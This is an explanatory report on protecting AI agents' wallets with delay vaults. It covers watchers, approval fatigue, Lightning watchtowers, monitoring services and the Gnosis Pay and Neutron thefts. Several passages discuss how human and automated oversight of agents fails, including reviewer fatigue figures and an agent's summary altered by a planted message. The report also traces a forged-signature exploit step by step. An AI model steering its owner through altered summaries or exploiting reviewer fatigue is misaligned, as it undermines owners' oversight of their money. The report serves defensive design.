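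To judge an ordinary payment, the watcher needs to know the agent's task and the payees the owner expects, as well as decode the transaction. Suppose the owner has told the agent to renew a hosting contract for about $6,000, and one of these transactions appears in the queue.

| Queued transaction | What would expose the theft |
|---|---|
| A delegate call that replaces the account's code | The decoded transaction |
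| $6,000 to a stranger for consulting | The agent's task, which involves no consulting |
| $6,000 for hosting, on an invoice with a thief's address | The supplier's real address |
| $6,000 to the supplier's real address, which a thief now controls | A phone call to the supplier |

A company that watches only the ledger would probably let the last three through, unless it already knew the thief's address. An AI model with only that information would have the same problem.

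The watcher should get the task from the owner's original instructions rather than the agent's summary, which a planted message may have changed. The agent also shouldn't maintain the list of payees, because a false invoice could then change both the payment and the list used to check it. An outside company running the check would learn the owner's suppliers and prices, so some owners may prefer to run it on their own machine.

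### Approval fatigue

*AESP*, the payment protocol that sends any action that fails its checks to the owner's device, names approval fatigue as a risk but has no results on it from simulations or tests on people. The owner can approve, reject or change each request, which expires after 30 minutes by default if unanswered. *AESP* warns that an attacker might send, for example, 50 requests in 30 minutes until the owner approves them without looking. The software doesn't limit the number of requests or detect fatigue.

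*AESP* plans a test with 1,500 synthetic requests, 1,000 of them attacks, but it assumes that the owner always responds correctly. About 950 attacks break at least one rule. The full design sends these to the owner, so a tired owner could approve any of them. The other 50 or so pass every rule individually, for instance by using up the daily budget in a few minutes, and never reach the owner. *AESP* also lets the owner freeze an agent, which rejects all its waiting requests, but a freeze can't recall a transaction the agent has already signed and released.

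*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes the largest test on people, though it concerned coding, not payments. In the test, 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

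Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone guarding their own money. People did better in the study of permission rules. Participants who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, approving 96 of 238, but each participant saw only seven such actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

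Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how reviewer fatigue affects safety, using 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches a set number of reviews, its capacity. After that, its reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is catching only half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so an owner can't use the simulation to determine how many alerts are too many.

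If a vault releases funds unless someone objects, ignoring an alert is as harmful as approving a withdrawal carelessly, so a few alerts about large transfers are better than one for every small payment. More context in each alert may also help. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of its coding agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

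### Lightning watchtowers

Lightning is a working example of outsourced watching during a delay. Two people put bitcoin into a shared channel and update their balances privately. Either can close the channel by publishing the latest signed version, but a cheat may publish an old version that gives them more. The cheat's money then stays locked, often for about a day, and during that time the other person can take it all with a penalty transaction. A watchtower is a program that watches for old versions and sends the penalty transaction for someone who is offline.

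Lightning Labs' *Watchtowers* explains how a watchtower can respond to cheating in a payment channel without controlling the user's money. The user signs a penalty transaction in advance and encrypts it with the ID of the cheating transaction. The tower receives the encrypted penalty and half of that ID. If a matching ID appears on the ledger, the tower can decrypt the penalty and publish it. Otherwise, it learns how often the channel changes, but not the balances.

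This privacy is possible because software can recognise an outdated balance with certainty. A request from a stolen agent key may look exactly like an honest one, so a delay vault's watcher needs more information and has to use judgement.

Paying tower operators has been difficult. Lightning Labs writes that operators either work for free or charge without guaranteeing success, and that people who want a tower typically run their own. Bitcoin Magazine had earlier reported plans for a market in paid towers and prepaid tokens. One obstacle is that cheating is rare. *Towards Secure and Efficient Payment Channels* (2018) proposes rewards for operators, but these cannot guarantee a profit, particularly when no fraud occurs.

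*Fail-safe Watchtowers and Short-lived Assertions for Payment Channels* (2020) proposed holding the watchtower's fee in a contract, from which the customer can reclaim it by proving that the tower failed to respond in time. *Hashcashed Reputation with Application in Designing Watchtowers* (2020) describes another design, Cerberus, which pays towers for each channel update and fines them for fraud. An owner could pay a delay vault's watcher a regular fee, but automatic refunds would be harder because a contract can verify that somebody published an old channel balance, but not that a hosting invoice was false. Paying for each cancellation would be worse than a regular fee, because it would reward the watcher for stopping honest payments.

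Nobody knows what share of cheating Lightning's watchers catch. *What Does It Cost to Force-Close a Lightning Channel?* (Kumar, 2026) reports 950 penalty transactions between January 2018 and October 2026, which took 11.4 bitcoin from the offenders. The count includes penalties that users' own software published. Cheating that nobody punished looks like an ordinary closure, so the total number of attempts is unknown.

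About a third of those penalties came from a single week in autumn 2026 and may have been for accidents. Kumar found that 305 of them, totaling 3.18 bitcoin, matched a software bug that could publish an outdated balance without the user intending it. Automated enforcement took the money regardless of intent. The ledger doesn't show whether the people who collected it had triggered the bug on purpose.

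### How accurate are monitoring services?

Commercial monitoring has a simpler business model, because the protocols, exchanges and wallet companies that want protection pay for it. Hypernative's *Onchain Monitoring & Automated Response* advertises alerts by email, Slack and Telegram, and automatic responses such as pausing a contract. The company claims to detect 99% of hacks more than two minutes before the first hostile transaction, with a false positive rate below 0.001%. Elsewhere, Hypernative puts detection at 99.8% and says its automatic controls protected $19.3 million when thieves attacked the trading protocol Balancer.

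These are company claims about attacks on protocols. Such attacks often involve visible preparation, such as publishing a hostile contract, but a thief with an agent's key can request a transfer without preparing anything visible. Quality varies between companies. Hypernative (2026) published a comparison from a large exchange in which its own service recognised 96% of tested scam addresses and two competitors recognised 40% and 28%. Even allowing for Hypernative's interest in the result, an owner shouldn't assume that any subscription will be good enough. A thief can also create a new address that isn't on anyone's list.

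Academic tests, again for protocols, show the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms more clearly. The system in *Blockchain Large Language Models* (2023) caught 35% of attacks when it flagged about 1% of transactions, and 58% when it flagged about 10%. Newer systems do better. *GenDetect* (2026) reports a 1% false positive rate and an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means finding every attack with no false alarms. *Detecting Various DeFi Price Manipulations with LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a language model on 968 suspicious transactions. The model flagged 153 as price manipulation and was right about 147 of them. It had up to 300 seconds per transaction, which would fit within a one-hour hold but could use up all of a five-minute one.

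### Do two watchers miss less than one?

Suppose each of two watchers misses 10% of thefts. If their mistakes are independent and either can cancel alone, a theft succeeds only when both miss it:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

With $98,000 in the vault, the second watcher cuts the vault's average loss per attempted theft from $9,800 to $980. But if both watchers rely entirely on the same alert feed, they miss the same thefts, and the average stays at $9,800.

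Most pairs of watchers would fall somewhere in between. Suppose the shared feed fails in 5% of thefts, and each watcher independently misses about 5.3% of the rest, so that each still misses 10% overall. Together they miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%

The average loss is then about $5,200. A third watcher on the same feed could not bring the share of missed thefts below 5%. Giving the second watcher a different source of data and a different way to receive alerts would be better than adding a third. Lightning Labs similarly recommends running a tower on a separate machine, network and site from the software it protects.

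In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer and people made overlapping mistakes. The reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those. Together they would have missed 110, or 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the reviewer alone. If their mistakes had been fully independent, they would have missed about 100. Adding people helped little because they caught so few dangerous commands overall. An owner who knows which payments to expect might catch more of what the reviewer misses.

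An owner can estimate how often a watcher misses thefts by planting tests, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends for human reviewers. The owner queues a suspicious transfer to an address they secretly control, so a missed test costs only the network fees. A few tests don't prove much, because a watcher who misses 22% of thefts would still pass twelve monthly tests in a row about one time in twenty.

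### The cost of false cancellations

Adding watchers who can each cancel a transfer alone also stops more honest transfers. In the table, each watcher is assumed to miss 10% of thefts and wrongly cancel 1% of honest transfers.

| Arrangement | Thefts missed | Honest transfers cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| One watcher | 10% | 1% |
| Two independent watchers, either can cancel | 1% | About 2% |
| Two independent watchers, both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |
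| Two watchers that rely entirely on the same feed | 10% | 1% |

Suppose an agent queues 500 honest transfers a year and each false cancellation costs $200 in late fees and extra work. One watcher wrongly cancels about five transfers a year, at a cost of $1,000. The same watcher catches 90% of thefts, which saves an average of $88,200 per attempt. If nobody else would have stopped those thefts, the watcher saves more than its false alarms cost even if thieves attack only once every 88 years.

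A less accurate watcher is harder to justify. With the 2023 system's 58% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate, the owner would lose $10,000 a year to 50 wrongly cancelled payments. The watcher would save about $56,800 per attempted theft, so it would be worthwhile only if thieves attacked at least once every six years.

The cost of each mistake also depends on the vault. With a Delay Modifier, a single false alarm can cancel the payments ahead of the flagged one in the queue as well. A wrongly cancelled loan repayment could cost far more than $200. When an alarm is uncertain, extending the wait and asking the owner is usually cheaper, provided the owner answers before the extra time runs out.

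## What happens when nobody is watching?

In the loss model with a one-day hold, almost all the remaining risk came from times when no watcher was active. Whether held transfers run or stop at those times depends on the default.

### A sleeping owner and an abandoned agent

The $100,000 account in the earlier example has $2,000 of instant float and a 24-hour hold. Its owner may be asleep for eight hours, or may have stopped watching the agent for good because they died, closed the business or lost interest.

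| Situation | Runs by default | Stops by default |
|---|---|---|
| Owner asleep, $98,000 theft in the queue | The owner wakes with at least 16 hours left to cancel | The theft waits, and the owner refuses it in the morning |
| Owner asleep, honest $6,000 bill in the queue | The payment goes through when the hold ends | The payment waits for the owner's approval |
| Agent abandoned, $98,000 theft in the queue | The thief has the money after a day | The money stays in the vault |
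| Agent abandoned, honest bills in the queue | The agent goes on paying until the money runs out | The agent spends its float and then can't pay |

A sleeping owner is a problem mainly when the hold is short. If a withdrawal goes through after five minutes unless the owner cancels it, a thief who starts at 2 a.m. has the money by 2:05. A vault that blocks withdrawals until the owner approves them is safe all night, but legitimate payments can expire before the owner wakes. With *AESP*'s 30-minute expiry, for example, an owner who sleeps for eight hours misses every request made in the first seven and a half hours.

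A longer hold does almost nothing to prevent theft from an abandoned agent, because nobody will cancel the withdrawal. The agent can also drain the account without a theft. If it spends $1,500 a day and its refills run by default, it will empty the account in about 67 days, perhaps on data that nobody reads. If the refills stop by default, it runs out of float on the second day. The other $98,000 is then safe, but inaccessible unless somebody finds the approving key.

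### Why Gnosis Pay had a three-minute delay

On 1 June 2026, thieves took about $1.5 million from customers of Gnosis Pay, a Visa debit card issuer, and part of the theft went through Delay Modifiers. The accounts belonged to cardholders, not AI agents, but an agent's owner might well use the same contract.

Each customer's money is in a separate Safe. According to Gnosis Pay's *About GP Safe*, the setup software replaces the Safe's owner with an address that nobody controls, then attaches two modules. The Roles Module lets the company collect card payments, up to a daily limit. The Delay Module, Gnosis Pay's name for the Delay Modifier, holds the customer's other transactions, typically for three minutes.

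Gnosis Pay explains that the three-minute wait gives it time to collect card payments. Suppose a customer with €100 in the account buys shoes for €80. The shop gets its confirmation immediately, but the money leaves the Safe slightly later. If the customer could withdraw the €100 in between, nothing would be left to pay for the shoes. The card also stops working while any other transfer is pending.

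The delay therefore existed mainly to protect card settlement from Gnosis Pay's own customers. The company also told customers that the delay gave them "a small window to cancel or block a transaction" that looked suspicious.

### How the attacker forged a request

The thieves exploited a convenience feature of the Delay Module and didn't need anybody's key. The module accepts a request from anyone if an enabled signer has signed it, so a customer can sign a withdrawal while somebody else submits it and pays the network fee.

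The module can check an ordinary key's signature with mathematics alone, but if the signer is a smart account, the module has to call that account's code, which returns a fixed four-byte value if the signature is valid. Youngman (2026) explains in *Post-Mortem*, the company's account of the theft, that the module read the returned data without checking whether the call had succeeded.

CertiK's *GnosisPay Incident Analysis* (2026) traces one forged request:

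1. The attacker asked a victim's Delay Module to queue a transfer to the attacker, and added a forged signature at the end of the request.
2. The signature named a smart account as the signer, so the module called that account to check it.
3. The forged data led the smart account to call a contract that the attacker had written.
4. The attacker's contract failed on purpose and returned the four-byte code for "valid" as its error message.
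5. The error message passed back to the Delay Module, which mistook it for a valid signature and queued the transfer.

The module's code accepts a contract's signature only if the owner has already enabled that contract as a signer, so this version of the attack shouldn't work on a Delay Module whose only signers are ordinary keys.

Verichains' *Gnosis Pay Exploit* (2026) dates the flaw to 28 October 2023, when a programmer removed the check for success on the same day the signature feature was added. Developers restored the check in a newer version of the library on 27 February 2026, about three months before the theft, but contracts already in use still contained the old code. Somebody therefore has to watch for security fixes as well as suspicious requests, and the owner of an abandoned vault will do neither.

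Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* (2026) lists Delay Modifier 1.1.0 and Roles Modifier 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 as the affected versions. It recommends removing them, which takes one transaction signed by the Safe's owners. Gnosis Pay's customers couldn't do this directly because their Safes' only owner was an address without a key. A member of the Safe forum suggested this arrangement as a way to make a delay impossible to bypass, but it also makes the money hard to rescue if the delay's code is faulty.

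### The timeline

CertiK doesn't give a time zone for its times, but they are probably in UTC, because GnosisScan displays UTC. If they were in US Eastern time, the first execution would have happened at 09:57 UTC, almost two hours after the company had found the flaw.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 29 May, 13:29 | The attacker deploys 41 contracts for the attack | CertiK |
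| Monday 1 June, 05:26 | A forged request enters a victim's queue | CertiK |
| 05:29 | The cooldown ends | Calculated from the three-minute delay |
| 05:57 | The attacker executes the request | CertiK |
| 06:17 | Monitoring flags the first large unauthorised transfer | Youngman |
| 08:06 | The company identifies the flaw | Youngman |

CertiK writes that the attacker queued 41 requests. Its times for the one it traces show a wait of 31 minutes and 25 seconds, about ten times the required cooldown. CertiK also writes that the attacker "waited days" for the cooldown to end, but those days were probably the weekend between deploying the contracts and using them.

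Estimates of the loss also differ. CertiK and Verichains put it at about $265,000. Youngman puts it at $1.5 million, plus about $300,000 in accounts that became inaccessible, across 5,281 wallets. CertiK counted 41 requests against "dozens" of accounts and considered only the Delay Module, while Youngman's total also covers the Roles Module. The smaller figure is therefore probably an early count of one part of the theft, and Youngman's is the better estimate of the whole.

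### Who could have cancelled the withdrawals?

Almost certainly nobody, even though the requests waited in public for half an hour.

The code lets only the module's owner skip a request. Gnosis Pay's help pages say the owner is the customer's personal wallet, but the developer guide describes something different. The code also lets only the owner add a signer, yet Gnosis Pay says the customer has to send that request through the queue and wait three minutes. A customer whose wallet owned the module could add a signer immediately. Most likely, each Safe owned its own Delay Module, and the customer could instruct the Safe only through the queue.

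If so, a cancellation also had to go through the queue. The three-minute wait was a smaller problem than the order of the queue, because the Delay Modifier executes requests in sequence. If the theft was request 7, the customer's cancellation would have been request 8, which could execute only after request 7 had gone through, expired or been skipped. The customer needed the cancellation to skip request 7, so it could not have executed in time to stop the theft.

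The other ways to save the money were unavailable too. A withdrawal to a safe address would have been stuck behind the theft, and the card didn't work while a request was pending. Gnosis Pay could collect card payments within the daily limit, but it tells customers that its support staff can't reverse transactions. Its *Account Kit*, the software for building apps on these accounts, lists functions for queuing and executing transactions, but none for cancelling them.

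During the attack, a Gnosis co-founder deleted a post urging customers to withdraw and explained that "most users will not be able to do so", according to Live Bitcoin News' *Gnosis Pay Bug Drains User Funds Despite Built-In Security Delay* (2026).

The module's owner can also set the cooldown to zero, so a customer who owned it directly could have withdrawn money already owed to a shop. This is presumably why customers were not made direct owners. A small contract that passed on only cancellations, like the one ENS uses, would have let customers cancel transfers without letting them change the cooldown. An agent's owner can test whether cancellation works before depositing any money by queuing a small transfer and cancelling it. If the cancellation enters the queue behind the transfer, nobody can cancel a transfer before it goes through.

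### An alert at the wrong end of the queue

The alert at 06:17 was about money leaving an account. It came 51 minutes after the forged request had entered the queue and 20 minutes after the attacker had executed it. (Monitoring may have missed the 05:57 transfer, or ignored it as too small.)

The Delay Module publishes an event for each new request, so the information needed for an earlier alert was public. Gnosis's analysts already collected these events to measure how often customers changed their accounts, but they combined the events into a daily count, which is far too slow for a three-minute delay.

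Each forged request might have looked like an ordinary withdrawal on its own, but dozens of unrelated customers sending money to the same few addresses within minutes would have looked unusual. If that pattern had triggered an alert, the company still couldn't have cancelled the requests, but it could have started its other emergency measures before the first money moved, such as pausing the bridge to other blockchains and giving the attacker's addresses to stablecoin issuers. Stablecoins made up about 57% of what the thieves took, so an early freeze might have saved a good part of it.

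The company covered the losses and restored full service to 99% of customers by 6 June. An agent's owner who sets up their own Safe has no company to cover losses or restore service.

### A theft from a blockchain in maintenance mode

A vault that blocks withdrawals unless they are approved can also fail when people lose interest, if a thief can obtain the approval. Neutron, a blockchain on which token holders vote on changes, entered maintenance mode in June 2026. White reported on 22 September, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, that someone had spent $20,200 on enough voting tokens to pass a proposal that gave them control of two applications holding $9.5 million.

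The vote was public, and rejecting the proposal would have stopped the attack. But the voting tokens had become so cheap that an attacker could buy enough to win for about 0.2% of the money at stake. The attacker moved $1.8 million to Ethereum before the operators paused Neutron and a connected blockchain, Cosmos Hub. The operators later recovered about 1.73 million ATOM, Cosmos Hub's token, from the attacker's wallet, but other Cosmos Hub users had to wait about 24 hours for the blockchain to restart.

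The approval process for an agent's vault can become insecure if nobody maintains it. Suppose the vault sends approval requests to an email address at the owner's business. If the business closes and its domain name lapses, a stranger could register the domain for a few dollars and receive the requests. An approval should therefore require a key that the owner holds, not just a reply to a message.

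### Alerts when a request enters the queue

The cheapest improvement is to send an alert when a request enters the queue instead of when the money leaves. A program can read the events from the ledger without paying network fees, and the owner can run more than one.

The alert also has to reach a person or program that can respond before the hold ends. With a three-minute hold, the responder has to be a program. In the loss model, a program that takes a minute on average to respond would stop about 95% of thefts, as long as it recognised them.

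The main drawback is that alerts take up the owner's attention, and most will be about honest payments. An alert system can also fail without anyone noticing, because the owner gets no alerts whether the monitor is broken or the queue is empty. A short daily message confirming that the monitor is working helps, but the owner has to notice when it doesn't arrive. A second program on a different network could raise an alarm if the message is missing.

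None of this helps an abandoned agent, whose alerts go to an inbox that nobody opens.

### Expiry of requests that nobody executes

Expiration did not stop the Gnosis Pay thieves. In the request that CertiK traced, the attacker acted about 28 minutes after the cooldown ended, so any expiration period on that account must have been longer than that. A ten-minute expiration period would have cancelled the request, but the attacker could have read the limit from the contract and acted sooner.

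Honest payments are more likely to expire than thefts, because the agent's program for executing them may have crashed. The agent would then have to request the payment again and wait another day.

Expired requests also block the queue until somebody clears them. According to *Clear Gnosis Pay delay queue*, a guide from the wallet company Zeal, a cardholder has to open the Delay Module on a ledger website, connect a wallet that can pay the network fee, and call the `skipExpired` function by hand before the card will work again. An agent's owner could have a small program clear the queue automatically.

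Expiry protects much better if only a watcher can execute requests. A thief's request then expires unless the watcher executes it, but so does every honest payment. Every covered transfer therefore needs action from a person or a reliable program.

### Paying only after a sign of life

The owner might want held transfers to run by default only while somebody is watching. The account's code could enforce this by requiring a recent check-in from a watcher before it executes any request.

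The watcher's check-in should come after the request has entered the queue. If the code only required a check-in within the previous 48 hours, a watcher could check in on Friday night and fall ill, and a theft queued at 2 a.m. on Saturday would still go through on Sunday. The check-in should also include the number of the last request the watcher has reviewed. A check-in for request 7 would then allow requests up to 7 to go ahead when their holds end, but not request 8.

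A daily check-in resembles an approval, but one signature can cover a whole day's queue of requests. With a network fee of ten cents, daily check-ins cost $36.50 a year. A program could send them automatically, but that would prove only that the program was running, not that anyone had understood the requests.

The larger drawback is that honest payments also stop whenever the watcher is inactive. In the main example, the watcher is inactive 10% of the time. With a one-day hold, blocking thefts during those absences cuts the expected loss per attempted theft from about $12,000 to $2,200, but a tenth of the honest payments would also be stuck until a watcher returned.

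Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many payments the agent queues. Suppose each late payment costs $200 in fees and extra work.

| Honest payments queued per year | Payments stuck | Yearly cost | How often thieves must attack for the rule to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | $10,000 | About once a year |
| 100 | 10 | $2,000 | About once every 5 years |
| 20 | 2 | $400 | About once every 25 years |

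An agent that queues 20 large payments a year should probably have such a rule. A busier agent would do better with a second independent watcher, so that a check-in from either is enough. If each watcher is inactive 10% of the time and their absences are unrelated, 5 of the 500 payments will be stuck instead of 50.

A thief who steals the check-in key along with the agent key can send false check-ins, so the thief's withdrawal request will go through unless somebody cancels it. A watcher can hold up every payment by refusing to check in, so the owner should be able to replace a watcher without that watcher's check-in.

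### A longer hold when the watcher is silent

A less drastic rule would lengthen the hold instead of stopping payments. For instance, a request could execute after one day if a watcher has checked in since the request entered the queue, and after seven days if nobody has.

An owner who spends five days in hospital would then come home in time to cancel a theft begun on the first night. Honest payments would also go through without the owner, but with a delay of up to six days. That would be acceptable for an invoice due in a month, but not for a loan repayment.

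In the main example, if the watcher returned and cancelled the theft in half of the cases where they had been inactive, the expected loss would be about $7,100, compared with $12,000 without the longer hold and $2,200 with payments stopped completely. For an abandoned agent, the longer hold only postpones the theft by six days.

The account's code has to contain this rule from the start, because changing the delay after the watcher disappears may be too slow. In OpenZeppelin's delay module for newer smart accounts, a new delay takes effect only after a transition period at least as long as the current delay. If an intruder queues a theft on Saturday under a one-day delay, an increase made later that day would take effect after the hold on the theft had ended. The Delay Modifier applies an increase immediately, but someone has to be available to make it.

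### Handing an abandoned account to somebody else

Requiring signs of life can stop a theft from an abandoned account, but it also leaves the money there indefinitely. Gnosis Pay warns that a customer who loses the only key to their wallet also loses access to the Safe. Optimism's liveness challenge addresses this problem by letting a fallback owner take over a Safe whose owners don't respond.

Suppose an agent's owner dies in March, having named a sister as the fallback owner and set a 30-day response period. In May the sister learns about the wallet and starts a challenge. Nobody responds, so in June she becomes the Safe's only owner and can move the money.

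The challenge doesn't protect the money before then. If the vault's transfers run by default, a thief needs only one day between March and June. If they stop by default, the money should still be there for the sister. The two controls work well together because the challenge removes the main disadvantage of stopping by default, that the money may stay locked forever.

This requires the owner to trust somebody else. Optimism assumes that the fallback owner is honest and able to act, and recommends giving that account stronger security than the Safe it can recover. A shorter response period speeds up a genuine rescue but makes a wrongful takeover easier while the owner is on holiday. With a 30-day period, an owner who checks once a month could miss the deadline for answering a challenge by a day or two, so weekly checks would be safer.

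The recovery feature works without Optimism's timelock guard, so an owner could add it to a compatible Safe that uses a Delay Modifier. But Optimism's specification doesn't say that a takeover disables other modules, so the sister should disable the Delay Modifier as soon as she takes control. Otherwise the agent, or anyone who has copied its key, could keep requesting transfers from the account.
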